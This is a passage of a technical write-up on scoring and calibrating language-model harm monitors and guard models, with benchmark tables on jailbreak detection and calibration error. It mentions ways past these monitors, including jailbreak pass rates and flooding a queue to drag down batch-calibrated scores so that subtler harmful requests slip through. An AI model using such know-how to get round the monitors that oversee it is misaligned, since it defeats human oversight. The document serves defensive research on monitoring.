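The 0.25 is the probability that the grade is 7 or more. Using this probability as the score minimises the Brier score for that yes-or-no outcome, and ranking items by it gives the best possible AUROC for separating grades of 7 and above from the rest.

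All of this assumes that the model's probabilities are right. Lukasik and colleagues defend this assumption with the argument from the training loss. That argument favours base models, but they tested instruction-tuned models.

A monitor that looks for rare serious harm should use the chance of a grade at or above a cut-off, which should be the lowest grade at which the team would want to act. The message above has a mean of 3.56 and a one-in-four chance of being serious. A second message, with a probability of 0.44 on grade 3 and 0.56 on grade 4, has the same mean but is certain to be mild. The mode and the median are even worse than the mean here, because they rank the mild message higher, at 4 against 1 or 2 for the first. The first message's chance of being serious converts to log-odds of ln(0.25 / 0.75) = −1.10, which is a verdict score with four grades on the "unsafe" side.

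The median is a good choice when extreme values are mostly mistakes. *OmniPred* (2024) describes a language model trained to predict numerical results, which sometimes got an exponent or a leading digit badly wrong. On one group of tasks, the average error was 0.15 with the median and 0.23 with the mean. The median is a worse fit for a harm monitor because it ignores an unlikely high grade, which may be the only warning.

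### Tests of the whole distribution

Probability-weighted grades for language-model judges date back to *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to grade news summaries from 1 to 5 on qualities such as coherence. One digit, such as 3, usually dominated the written grades, and the models wrote whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, so many summaries tied. Replacing each written grade with the mean of the model's probability distribution over grades raised the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4.

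GPT-4's token probabilities weren't available at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them from 20 sampled grades. Sampling so few grades would be a poor way to look for rare harm, because a grade with a probability of 0.03 is missing from 20 samples more than half the time.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) ran a larger test in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. They had four judges, none of them a base model, assess pairs of chatbot responses, and checked whether the response that people preferred ranked higher. Across several prompt formats, the mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 cases. The table shows the format closest to safety scoring, in which the judge grades each response separately from 1 to 9 without writing any reasoning first. The safety column covers the part of the RewardBench benchmark that tests harmful requests and harmless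 requests that sound harmful.

| Judge | All of RewardBench, mode | All of RewardBench, mean | Safety part, mode | Safety part, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 88.5% | 89.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.7% | 72.1% | 75.7% | 79.6% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66.0% | 75.2% | 73.4% | 76.6% |

The mean helps every judge, but the gain on safety is only about a third of the overall gain. The mode does worse mostly because of ties. Llama's most likely grade was the same for both responses in 35% of pairs, and the mean still scored 69% on those pairs.

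Wang and colleagues also tried summaries that are averse to risk. Their scale measured quality, so the risk was a low grade, and they subtracted a measure of how far the distribution extends below the mean. This raised Llama's accuracy slightly, from 79.3% to 79.9%. On a harm scale the risk is at the other end, so the equivalent is

mean + √( Σ P(g) × (g − mean)² ), with the sum running over grades g above the mean.

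This gives 5.92 for the first message and 3.89 for the second, although both have the same mean grade. It could suit a team that can't agree on one cut-off. A more extreme version takes the grade at the 99th percentile, which is 10 for the first message. With a base model, this would probably flag far too many messages, since the model may assign 1% probability to the top grade for many harmless ones.

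### When "10" is two tokens

Some tokenizers store "10" as one token and others as "1" followed by "0". With the second kind, the probability of the first token "1" includes both the mildest grade, 1, and the worst, 10. In the example, that probability would be 0.35 + 0.03 = 0.38. Counting all of it as grade 1 would lower the mean from 3.56 to 3.29 and the chance of 7 or more from 0.25 to 0.22.

The error is much greater for the items that matter most. A message with probabilities of 0.70 on grade 10, 0.20 on 9 and 0.10 on 8 has a mean grade of 9.6. Someone who reads only the first token gets a mode of 1, a mean of 3.3 and a 0.30 chance of 7 or more, so the most dangerous message in the queue may be treated as mild.

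*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a problem with a 0-to-100 scale that the researchers found in a check before the main experiment. The first token from the judge, Qwen2.5 72B Instruct, was almost always a single digit. The planned code would have read a coherence score of 85 as 8 and rejected every response as incoherent, without raising an error. The researchers switched to reading the written number, though this gave mostly round scores.

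There are three ways to keep the distribution and avoid the fault:

- **A scale from 0 to 9.** Every grade is then one digit. The model may still start to write "10" if it takes the scale to be out of ten, so the document should contain graded entries that use 0 and 9.
- **Letters.** The letters A to J are single tokens in the main tokenizers. *ArtiMuse* (2025), on a model that rates the beauty of images, tested the letters a to y as steps of four points on a 0-to-100 scale. But fine-tuning taught that model the order of the letters. A base model has to pick it up from the document, and it may favour some letters whatever they stand for.
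- **Reading the second token.** One adds "1" to the document and reads the probability of "0" after it. In the example this would be 0.079, and 0.38 × 0.079 = 0.03 is the probability of grade 10. Nearly all of the remaining 0.35 belongs to grade 1, apart from continuations such as "1.5".

The last method works for any number, as it does for a verdict word of several tokens. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) scores numbers this way in Qwen models and reuses the computation for the shared part of the text, so the extra passes take little compute. A 1-to-10 scale needs one extra pass. If the tokenizer splits numbers into digits, a 0-to-100 scale needs ten extra passes, one after each digit from 1 to 9 and one after "10".

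Fine scales also work poorly with interfaces that return only the most likely tokens. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) averages grades from 0 to 100 over the 20 tokens that OpenAI's interface makes visible, so at least 81 of the 101 grades are missing. These are the unlikely grades, and losing them hardly affects a mean but can remove the tail that a harm monitor needs. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) gives any missing grade on a five-point scale a probability of 0.00001. For rare harm, a more cautious value is the upper limit, the probability of the least likely visible token.

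### Favourite numbers and uneven steps

People and models both give some numbers more often than others. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on 13 scales and converted all the grades to a range of 0 to 100. After conversion, 14.2% of grades differed by more than ten points from the grade the same answer got on a 0-to-5 scale. The share was 19.9% for tasks that call for judgement, such as assessing a piece of writing, and 11.8% for tasks with a checkable answer. Safety is closer to the first kind.

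Some of the scales were deliberately odd. A range of 6.0 to 7.0 moved 16.0% of grades by more than ten points, but a range of 6.2 to 7.2 moved 81.5%. A likely reason is that the judge gave excellent answers a round 7.0, which is only 80% of the way up the second range. An instruction-tuned model wrote these grades, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect is in a base model's probabilities.

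A base model's default grades probably come from the ratings in its training data, where reviews out of ten are common. If it defaults to 7 when the text gives no clear sign, using the probability of 7 or more as the harm score will make unclear messages look harmful. A cut-off of 8 avoids this, and lowers the score in the example from 0.25 to 0.17. One can find the default grades by averaging the grade probabilities over a few hundred ordinary messages and looking for peaks.

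The mean also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 9 to 10, which is a problem on a harm scale. The first step might separate a harmless message from a rude one, and the second might separate a murder from a massacre. Suppose each grade is twice as bad as the one below, with values running from 1 for grade 1 to 512 for grade 10. The two messages that tied at 3.56 now average 46.4 and 6.2. The mode, the median and the chance of 7 or more stay the same, because they don't depend on how far apart the grades are. Anyone who uses a mean on a harm scale should therefore first write down what each grade is worth.

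A scale that runs to ten may not be the best choice either. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 people and six instruction-tuned models grade 150 items, some of them from a toxicity benchmark, on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Overall, people and models agreed best on the 0-to-5 scale and worst on the 0-to-10 scale. All three scales allowed fractions, so the result concerns the range of numbers rather than how many grades were available.

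### Whether describing the scale helps

Numbers have no built-in link to harm, so the document has to supply one:

> Harm log. 0 = harmless, 3 = petty or rude, 6 = could injure someone, 9 = could kill many people.
> Message: What time does the pharmacy close?
> Harm: 0
> Message: How do I open my neighbour's shed without the key?
> Harm:

We found no test of such descriptions with a base model. When Liu and colleagues removed the description of the quality GPT-4 was grading, the correlation between its grades and human ratings fell from 0.514 to 0.479. That is a modest loss for a model that has already learned what "coherence" means. A base model may gain less from a description because it isn't trained to follow one, but the description also makes the document look like a careful grader's work.

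Graded examples seem to matter more. The best evidence comes from *SelfGrader*, which uses instruction-tuned models to detect jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safety training). Its prompt defines both ends of the scale and lists ten categories of harm. When the researchers kept this text but removed the graded examples, the share of attacks that got through rose from 2.5% to 70.3%, while the false-positive rate fell from 1.9% to 0.7%. The threshold stayed at the middle of the scale, so part of this change may be a general drop in grades that a lower threshold would fix. Still, the definitions and categories alone were not enough to put most attacks in the upper half of the scale.

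Examples can also change the policy. *SelfGrader* normally lets medical questions through. After the researchers added medical questions to the categories and to the high-graded examples, it blocked 94% of one medical set and 93% of another, while false positives on ordinary instructions rose only from 1.36% to 1.40%.

### How SelfGrader works

*SelfGrader* reads the logits of the number tokens at the first position of the answer, by default for the grades 0 to 100. It does this with two prompts, one asking how malicious the user's message is and the other how benign. A softmax over the number tokens gives the probabilities, and each prompt yields a mean grade. With a top grade of T, the final score is

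score = ½ × malicious grade + ½ × (T − benign grade),

and the filter blocks a message that scores above T / 2. Suppose that on a 0-to-9 scale a message gets 5.5 for malice and 7.5 for benignness. The score is ½ × 5.5 + ½ × 1.5 = 3.5, below the threshold of 4.5, so the message passes. The malice prompt alone would have blocked it. Both grades are high, which suggests a lean towards high numbers, and the combination cancels that lean in the same way as asking a yes/no question in both directions. Without the benign prompt, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.9% to 29.3%, and the filter blocked 77% of harmless programming tasks.

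The table compares *SelfGrader*, running on Llama 3 8B Instruct, with other filters that check the prompt before the chatbot answers. The attacks column is an average over six kinds of jailbreak. The overall false-positive rate is an average over the two harmless sets shown and two more sets, of mathematics and programming problems.

| Filter | Attacks let through | False positives, ordinary instructions | False positives, alarming but harmless prompts | False positives, average of four sets |
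|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfGrader | 2.5% | 1.4% | 6.3% | 1.9% |
| GuardReasoner | 24.1% | 1.5% | 9.6% | 2.8% |
| WildGuard | 39.0% | 2.7% | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| Llama Guard | 70.1% | 0.4% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| QGuard | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

*SelfGrader* catches far more attacks than the three usable alternatives at a similar false-positive rate. The 1.9% rate understates its errors on difficult traffic because it includes mathematics and programming problems, none of which were flagged by any filter in the table except QGuard. The 6.3% rate on alarming prompts is a better estimate. Its weakest result was on jailbreaks in Bengali, 11.8% of which got through.

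*SelfGrader* keeps only the most likely fifth of the grades, which is wrong for a monitor of rare harm. On a ten-grade scale this would keep two grades, so the message in the worked example would score 1.36, which leaves out its 0.25 chance of serious harm. On the 0-to-100 scale, the trimming reduced the share of hand-written jailbreaks that got through from 7.7% to 1.3%, but raised false positives on alarming prompts from 4.8% to 6.3%.

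The results on Qwen2.5 7B need checking. *SelfGrader* reports 100 number tokens for this model, with no missed attacks and no false positives. But the larger Qwen2.5 judge that would have read 85 as 8 wrote its numbers one digit at a time. If the 7B model does the same, most of the 100 numbers have no token of their own, and it is unclear what the perfect scores measured.

### What a grade adds and what it costs

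A binary verdict score mixes the chance that a message breaks the rules with how badly it breaks them. A message that certainly breaks a minor rule can score higher than one with a 25% chance of being a bomb plot. A distribution over grades separates the two, so one reading can support several actions. A team could send a warning when the chance of a grade of 4 or more is high, and call a human reviewer when the chance of 7 or more exceeds a much lower threshold. For the message in the example, these chances are 0.35 and 0.25.

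It is less clear that grades improve detection itself. On Llama 3, *SelfGrader* let through 11.1% of attacks with only the grades 0 and 1, 6.0% with ten grades, 2.5% with 101 and 2.2% with 1,000. *SelfGrader* gives a false-positive rate only for the 101-grade version (1.9%), so the finer scales may simply have flagged more inputs, harmless ones included. Wang and colleagues found no benefit from finer grades when they used the mean. Going from 9 grades to 99 left Llama's accuracy at 79.3% and lowered GPT-4o's from 88.0% to 86.7%.

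Grades also need more preparation, which includes checking ten tokens instead of two, choosing a cut-off, and collecting examples at several levels of harm. Reviewers will disagree more about these levels than about a plain "safe" or "unsafe". The probability of a grade of 7 or more is still only the model's prediction of how a grader would score the message, and turning it into a probability of harm requires labelled cases. For a filter with a single action, it is better to start with the binary verdict and switch to grades only if they give a higher AUROC on the same labelled messages.

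## Correcting the prompt's bias with content-free inputs

The log around the shed message has one earlier entry, with the verdict "safe". That alone may make a base model more likely to write "safe" again, whatever the next message is. Contextual calibration measures this bias with a content-free input, such as "N/A", and removes it without any labelled cases. This works well for sorting film reviews, but a blank message is safe, not neutral, so the correction can introduce a new bias.

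### Where the bias comes from

Zhao and colleagues traced the bias in GPT-3 to three causes. One is majority label bias, a tendency to repeat the most common label among the prompt's examples. On DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3's accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one, because the model often repeated that example's category.

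Recency bias is a tendency to repeat labels that appear near the end of the prompt. When the prompt contained three positive film reviews followed by one negative review, the same model labeled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. Changing only the order of one set of four examples raised accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

Common token bias makes a model favour words that are frequent in its training data. GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist" on DBpedia, although the two categories were equally common.

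A realistic moderation log is likely to cause all three biases, and each one lowers the verdict score. Most of the log's entries are harmless, so "safe" is the majority label and probably the most recent one. "Safe" is also a far more common word than "unsafe".

### Subtracting a constant

Contextual calibration measures the combined effect. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt with one negative review and one positive review, followed by "N/A" as the review to classify. Ideally the model would be evenly divided, but it gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. They correct for this with

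q = W p, where W = diag(p_cf)⁻¹.

Here p lists the label probabilities for the real item and p_cf lists those for the content-free input. Multiplying p by the diagonal matrix W divides each label's probability by that label's content-free probability. Rescaling the results to sum to one gives the corrected probabilities.

For two verdict words, this divides the odds of "unsafe" by the content-free odds. In logarithms,

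corrected verdict score = s − s_cf,

where s_cf is the verdict score of the content-free input. Suppose that "N/A" in the shed log gives "unsafe" a rescaled probability of 0.20. Then s_cf = ln(0.20 / 0.80) = −1.39, and the shed message's score rises from −0.85 to 0.54, which is a probability of 0.63. The message is now on the other side of 0.5.

With one prompt and two verdict words, s_cf is the same for every message, so subtracting it leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged and only moves the effective threshold. An item's corrected probability is above 0.5 if its original probability was above the content-free one. Correcting with the "N/A" reading of 61.8% therefore raises the cut-off for "Positive" from 0.5 to 0.618. The cut-off of 0.68 that fixed Zhao and colleagues' other film-review prompt worked the same way.

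A team that sets its threshold on labelled cases therefore gains nothing from this correction, because the threshold already accounts for any constant shift in the scores. The correction is useful when there are no labels, or when scores from several versions of the prompt need a common zero. It can change the ranking if the prompt differs between items, for example when a program picks new examples for each message. It can also change the ranking of graded scores, because each of the ten grades has its own divisor.

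The corrected numbers can mislead anyone who uses them as probabilities, because Zhao and colleagues' general formula passes W p through a softmax instead of rescaling it. The softmax leaves the chosen label unchanged but pulls the probabilities towards the middle. With the content-free reading of 61.8%, a review with a probability of 1 for positive before the correction would come out at only 0.83.

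Correction raised accuracy substantially where the bias was large. With the largest GPT-3, accuracy at sorting news by topic with four examples rose from 61.0% to 85.9%. Accuracy on film reviews with eight examples was already 95.6%, and it ended at 95.3%. The choice of content-free input also affected the results. On film reviews with one example, accuracy was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% with "the" as the reference, 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.3% with a string of random letters. Zhao and colleagues averaged over "N/A", "[MASK]" and the empty string, which gave 79.0%.

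These results depend on balanced classes and a neutral content-free input. The film reviews were about half positive and half negative, and "N/A" is arguably neither. A moderation queue is not evenly split between safe and unsafe content, and "N/A" is not neutral between those two labels.

### A blank message is a safe message

A moderator would mark an empty message safe, so a model that predicts "safe" for it with 99% probability is right. A method that treats this prediction as bias will push the scores for every other message towards "unsafe".

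*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) provides the fullest test of this correction on safety data. The researchers measured the calibration of nine guard models on 12 datasets. All nine models can judge chatbots' responses, and six can also judge users' prompts. The models are fine-tuned, so the size of their errors is weak evidence about base models, but the correction is calculated the same way for both.

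Before any correction, the guard models were poorly calibrated and mostly overconfident. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most verdicts with over 90% confidence. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. On prompts rewritten as jailbreaks, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. Its ECE on responses also varied with the chatbot that wrote them, from 9.2% for Qwen to 37.3% for Koala.

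Liu and colleagues then tried three corrections. The first was temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a number fitted on labelled cases. They fitted it on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones, and used the same number everywhere. It lowered the average error of four of the six models on prompts and eight of the nine on responses, usually by less than three points. Part of the improvement on prompts was on XSTest, the same data used for fitting.

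The second method was contextual calibration, with a single space as the content-free input. It lowered the average error on prompts for five of the six models, and Liu and colleagues conclude that it is the more effective method for prompts. But two of their seven prompt datasets, SimpleSafetyTests and the HarmBench prompts, contain no safe prompts. The table averages those two separately from the five mixed sets.

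| Guard model | Blank prompt scored "safe" | Odds of "unsafe" multiplied by | ECE on mixed sets, before | ECE on mixed sets, after | ECE on all-harmful sets, before | ECE on all-harmful sets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 75.5% | 3.1 | 19.7% | 17.8% | 50.4% | 45.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9% | 90 | 20.7% | 22.0% | 28.4% | 14.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5% | 9.5 | 19.2% | 19.9% | 8.2% | 4.3% |
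| Aegis Guard Defensive | 29.4% | 0.42 | 19.7% | 15.2% | 30.1% | 38.2% |
| Aegis Guard Permissive | 53.1% | 1.1 | 15.5% | 15.7% | 38.0% | 36.9% |
| WildGuard | 99.5% | 199 | 18.1% | 33.7% | 5.4% | 0.2% |

On the mixed sets, contextual calibration helped only two of the six models. Much of its apparent success comes from the all-harmful sets, where pushing scores towards "unsafe" can't produce a false alarm. The five models that classified a blank prompt as safe all improved on the all-harmful sets. Aegis Guard Defensive, the only model that classified it as unsafe, got worse on the all-harmful sets and better on the mixed ones.

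The correction can be very large. WildGuard gave a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 0.995 / 0.005 = 199. A prompt with a 0.02 probability of being unsafe has odds of about 0.0204, which become 4.06, or a probability of 0.80. At a cut-off of 0.5, every prompt whose probability of being unsafe was above 0.005 before the correction is flagged. On OpenAI Moderation, where 1,158 of the 1,680 prompts are safe, WildGuard's ECE rose from 33.8% to 58.7%. For comparison, a program that answered "unsafe" to every prompt with complete certainty would have an ECE of 69% on that set.

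The same program would have an ECE of zero on SimpleSafetyTests and the HarmBench prompts. WildGuard's error fell from 4.4% to 0.2% on SimpleSafetyTests and from 6.3% to 0.1% on the HarmBench prompts, mainly a sign that the model now calls almost everything unsafe. A calibration error measured only on harmful items can't account for false alarms, so it is not a sound basis for choosing a correction.

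Even the mixed sets make a correction that favours "unsafe" look better than it would on ordinary traffic. Their share of harmful prompts ranges from 13% in ToxicChat, which consists of real users' messages to a chatbot, to 65% in the Aegis set, while the share in ordinary traffic is usually far lower.

Contextual calibration did worse on responses, where it raised the average error of seven of the nine models. MD-Judge's error rose from 11.4% to 33.3%. Liu and colleagues suggest that a blank gives a poor estimate of the bias when the real input is a long exchange. They also found that a blank response isn't free of content when it follows a user's prompt. Llama Guard 3 gave blank responses an average 62.9% probability of being safe after safe prompts and 16.4% after unsafe ones, although an empty response is harmless in both cases.

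### Random words from the domain

A longer text that resembles the real messages may be a better reference than a single meaningless token. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, identified a bias that "N/A" can't reveal. They gave GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, random words in place of a tweet and asked for a label of "neutral" or "hate". The model gave the two labels similar probabilities when the words were random English words, but it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 when they were random words from the tweets in the dataset.

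They call this domain-label bias and give a medical example. Descriptions of patients are mostly about people who are ill, so ordinary medical words make "sick" more likely than "healthy" even when they give no information about the particular patient. Text from a forum for locksmiths or security researchers would cause the same problem for a safety judge, because words such as "bypass" and "exploit" are normal there.

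Their remedy, domain-context calibration, takes these steps:

1. Collect the words of a number of unlabelled messages. Fifty messages were enough in their tests.
2. Draw words at random until the text is as long as an average message.
3. Put this text in the prompt and read the label probabilities.
4. Repeat this 20 times and average the probabilities.
5. Divide each real item's label probabilities by these averages.

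In the hate example the correction multiplies the odds of "hate" by 0.05 / 0.95, or 1/19. That lowers a log-odds score by 2.94.

Fei and colleagues tested the method on 24 datasets. Detection tasks, such as finding hate speech, had the largest domain-label bias. The table gives the macro-F1, the average of the labels' F1 scores, on three sets of tweets that test for hate, irony and offensive language. The hate and offensive-language sets are close to safety work.

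| Model | Examples in prompt | Uncorrected | Contextual calibration | Domain-context calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 0 | 56.0 | 30.9 | 65.9 |
| GPT-J | 8 | 50.8 | 48.4 | 64.2 |
| GPT-3 | 0 | 51.5 | 36.2 | 61.4 |
| GPT-3 | 8 | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |

Both models are base models, so this is the most relevant evidence on harmful text. Contextual calibration made results much worse when the prompt had no examples, while calibrating with domain words improved them in every row. Neither adding examples nor using a larger GPT-3 removed the bias.

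Fei and colleagues removed the domain-label bias by replacing "neutral" and "hate" with "X" and "Y", and GPT-J did better than it had with the original names uncorrected. It did better still with the original names after domain-context calibration. So "safe" and "unsafe" are still reasonable verdict words, even though they are loaded, if the reference is good.

Domain words may not be neutral in a moderation queue, despite the results in the table. The hate dataset has nearly balanced classes, so its word pool includes a lot of hateful language. A queue in which one message in a hundred is harmful would supply mostly harmless words. If random texts made from those words get an average probability of 0.05 for "unsafe", the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 19, which is the wrong direction for a queue of mostly harmless messages. The method can therefore hurt when ordinary vocabulary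 biases the model toward "safe", though it helps when the bias is toward "unsafe".

### Averaging over a batch

*Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) argues that artificial inputs are unreliable altogether. One of the paper's tasks asks whether a sentence answers a question. When both are replaced with "N/A", the model takes the match as a sign that the answer is yes. On this task, contextual calibration cut the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S model from 81.2% to 56.9%. A safety judge that reads both a user's prompt and a chatbot's response could have a similar problem.

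Batch calibration uses real items instead. It averages the model's probabilities over a batch of unlabelled items and divides each item's probabilities by that average:

b = (1/M) × Σ P(unsafe | message i), with the sum running over the M messages in the batch, and

corrected verdict score = s − ln(b / (1 − b)).

The probabilities are already available, so this takes no extra forward passes. A running average can update b as new messages arrive, and about ten unlabelled items were enough for good results. On 13 language tasks, none of them about safety, the method raised PaLM 2-S's average score from 66.2% to 74.4%. Contextual calibration lowered it to 62.4%, and domain-context calibration lowered it to 65.0%.

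Batch calibration assumes that a fair model would give each label the same average probability. That is reasonable on a test set with equal numbers of each label. In a queue where 1% of messages are unsafe, a well-calibrated model should give "unsafe" an average probability of 0.01. The correction treats this average as a bias and multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 0.99 / 0.01 = 99.

Take 1,000 messages, ten of them unsafe:

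| Messages | Original probability | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|
| 900 harmless | 0.002 | 0.17 |
| 90 harmless but slightly odd | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| 10 unsafe | 0.55 | 0.99 |

The average original probability is 0.01. At a cut-off of 0.5, the uncorrected scores flag only the ten unsafe messages. The corrected scores flag 100 messages, 90 of them harmless. The false-positive rate rises from zero to 9% and precision drops from 100% to 10%, although the ranking is still perfect.

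Liu and colleagues' results fit this account. On ToxicChat, where 13% of prompts are harmful, batch calibration raised the ECE of all six guard models, with Aegis Guard Permissive's rising from 8.2% to 27.9%. On SimpleSafetyTests, where every prompt is harmful, it again raised the ECE of all six, because it lowered scores as if some of the prompts were safe. Liu and colleagues suspect that such differences in label frequency cause the method to fail.

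A running average also gives attackers some control over the filter. If they flood the queue with obviously harmful messages and raise the average from 0.01 to 0.30, the multiplier falls from 99 to 2.3, and every message's score falls too. A subtler harmful request might then pass.

### A small balanced set

A few labelled real items can also serve as a reference. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) average each answer's log-probability over a calibration set in which every answer is correct equally often. They then subtract that average from the answer's log-probability on every other item. About 100 labelled items gave stable results.

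For two verdict words, this correction subtracts the balanced set's average verdict score, which is the midpoint between the unsafe and harmless averages. If 50 unsafe messages average 0.4 and 50 harmless ones average −2.0, the constant subtracted is −0.8, and a corrected score of zero lies halfway between the two averages. The rarity of unsafe messages in the queue doesn't affect the constant, because the set is balanced using labels. The midpoint may not be the best cut-off. The cut-off should be higher if harmless scores are more spread out than unsafe ones, or if false alarms are especially harmful.

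Bhatt and Ivanova tested both base and instruction-tuned models, though not on safety. The table gives the accuracy of the base Llama 3.1 8B model on four yes/no tests, with two solved questions in the prompt.

| Test | Uncorrected | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 74.2% | 86.0% | 86.3% | 86.6% |
| Short reading passages | 59.0% | 70.8% | 85.5% | 87.9% |
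| Properties of objects | 79.0% | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.0% |
| Everyday knowledge | 65.9% | 72.5% | 71.9% | 72.5% |

RBCorr added 14 points on average to the base model but only about two to the tuned version, which was less biased before correction. So a base model has more to gain from a good correction. Batch calibration did about as well as RBCorr, as expected on test sets with equal numbers of "yes" and "no". Their results should differ in a queue where harm is rare. Contextual calibration lowered the base model's accuracy by 9.5 to 14 points with four lettered options instead of "yes" and "no".

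The constant does not transfer well between models, prompts or datasets. Bhatt and Ivanova tested such transfers and counted one as successful if the correction kept at least 80% of its improvement in both bias and accuracy. Only 10% of transfers between models succeeded, along with 10% between prompt formats and 22% between datasets. A team that edits its log or changes its model should measure the constant again.

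Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, compared corrections on 279 tasks with ten base and instruction-tuned models. Contextual calibration improved accuracy little or not at all, and often made tuned models more biased. Domain-context calibration helped mainly when the prompt had few or no examples. Their own method needs no labels beyond those already in the prompt. It hides each labelled example in turn, has the model predict its label from the others, and estimates the bias from these predictions. It was the most accurate of the three calibration methods.

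The 16 labelled entries in a moderation log could serve as the reference in this way. A variant needs less computation because a single forward pass already gives the model's probabilities at every earlier "Verdict:" in the log. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* uses those earlier predictions and the known labels as a small validation set, from which a small trained network estimates how far to trust the next prediction. This lowered average ECE by 41% to 73% in four models that were not used to train the network. Unlike the bias corrections, this method aims at statistical calibration.

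### The correction in a working gate

Son (2026), in *Governed MCP*, uses a blank-based correction in a security gate for AI agents. An agent is a model that acts through tools, for instance by deleting files or sending data over the network. Before each such action, the gate asks an instruction-tuned model about it and compares the logits of "Dangerous" and "Safe". This component is called ProbeLogits. It measures the bias once on seven blank prompts and subtracts it, scaled by a strength setting α:

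score = logit(Dangerous) − logit(Safe) − α × bias.

Setting α to 0 applies no correction, and setting it to 1 applies full contextual calibration. Zhou and colleagues describe a version of their method that learns a similar correction strength from labelled data. With two verdict words and one prompt, changing α moves the threshold without changing how cases are ranked, so tuning α on labelled cases is the same as tuning the threshold.

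Son reports that the correction raised accuracy from 64.8% to 87.1% on a test of 260 operating-system actions. Son wrote and labelled this test, and 176 of the actions are dangerous. Answering "dangerous" every time would score 67.7%, slightly better than the uncorrected model. A shift towards "dangerous" would raise accuracy much more on such a test than on an agent's ordinary work, where most actions are harmless. On Son's second test, which has 37 dangerous and 64 harmless tool calls, the complete gate caught 30 of the dangerous calls and blocked 9 of the harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 14%.

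The results on XSTest are more worrying. ProbeLogits flagged nearly all of the unsafe prompts, but also many of the safe ones.

| Model | Unsafe prompts flagged | Safe prompts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 86.4% | 0.649 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.5% | 51.6% | 0.749 |
| Mistral 7B | 99.5% | 55.6% | 0.740 |

Flagging every prompt in XSTest would give an F1 of 0.615, and the Qwen version barely does better. The correction may not be the main cause, since XSTest is a hard test whose safe prompts are designed to sound alarming, and *Governed MCP* gives no uncorrected results for comparison. But a non-neutral blank would produce this pattern, and the gate's block rate of 98% to 99% on HarmBench can't rule that out because every prompt there is harmful.

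### Reference inputs for safety

A reference input for a safety judge should look like a real message in every respect except harm. *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to images. Its judge, an instruction-tuned model that reads images and text, answers yes/no questions such as whether an image shows a fatal injury. The paper compares the judge's scores for the same question with and without the image. The score without the image shows how much the wording alone favours "yes".

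They also compare the image with a second reference, a copy with the central object removed, to correct for misleading surroundings. In one example, the model said that an animal's throat had been slit because there was blood on the ground. The blood raises the score of both versions, so the difference between them mostly reflects the animal itself. Because this reference is specific to each image, it can correct the ranking as well as the threshold.

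The closest equivalent for text is a matched pair of harmful and harmless messages. For example, a team could pair "How do I open my neighbour's shed without the key?" with "How do I open my own shed without the key?" The two are about equally long and share nearly all their words, so a difference in their scores has little to do with topic or style. Writing a match for every incoming message would be slow, but a team can write 50 such pairs once and use the midpoint of their scores as the constant, as in RBCorr. If the harmful messages were instead all about weapons and the harmless ones all about cooking, the midpoint would depend on the choice of topics as much as on harm.

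A team that has no harmful examples can use harmless messages alone. Twenty or more ordinary messages from the queue, with typical lengths and topics, are a better reference than a blank input, as long as the team doesn't treat them as neutral. Their average score shows where harmless messages usually fall, so the cut-off should be well above it. Contextual calibration would treat the messages as neutral, put the cut-off at their average, and flag roughly half of all harmless traffic.

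For a judge of chatbot responses, a polite refusal or a plainly harmless answer to the same user prompt would be a natural reference. Subtracting its score would remove some of the bias toward an unsafe verdict that comes from the prompt alone. Liu and colleagues observed this bias with blank responses but didn't test such a correction.

With a base model, the verdict mass of each reference also needs checking, because a log keeper might well write "N/A" or "skipped" as the verdict after "Message: N/A". If "safe" and "unsafe" share only 2% of the probability, their ratio is a poor basis for correcting thousands of other scores. Ordinary messages are less likely to cause such low verdict mass.

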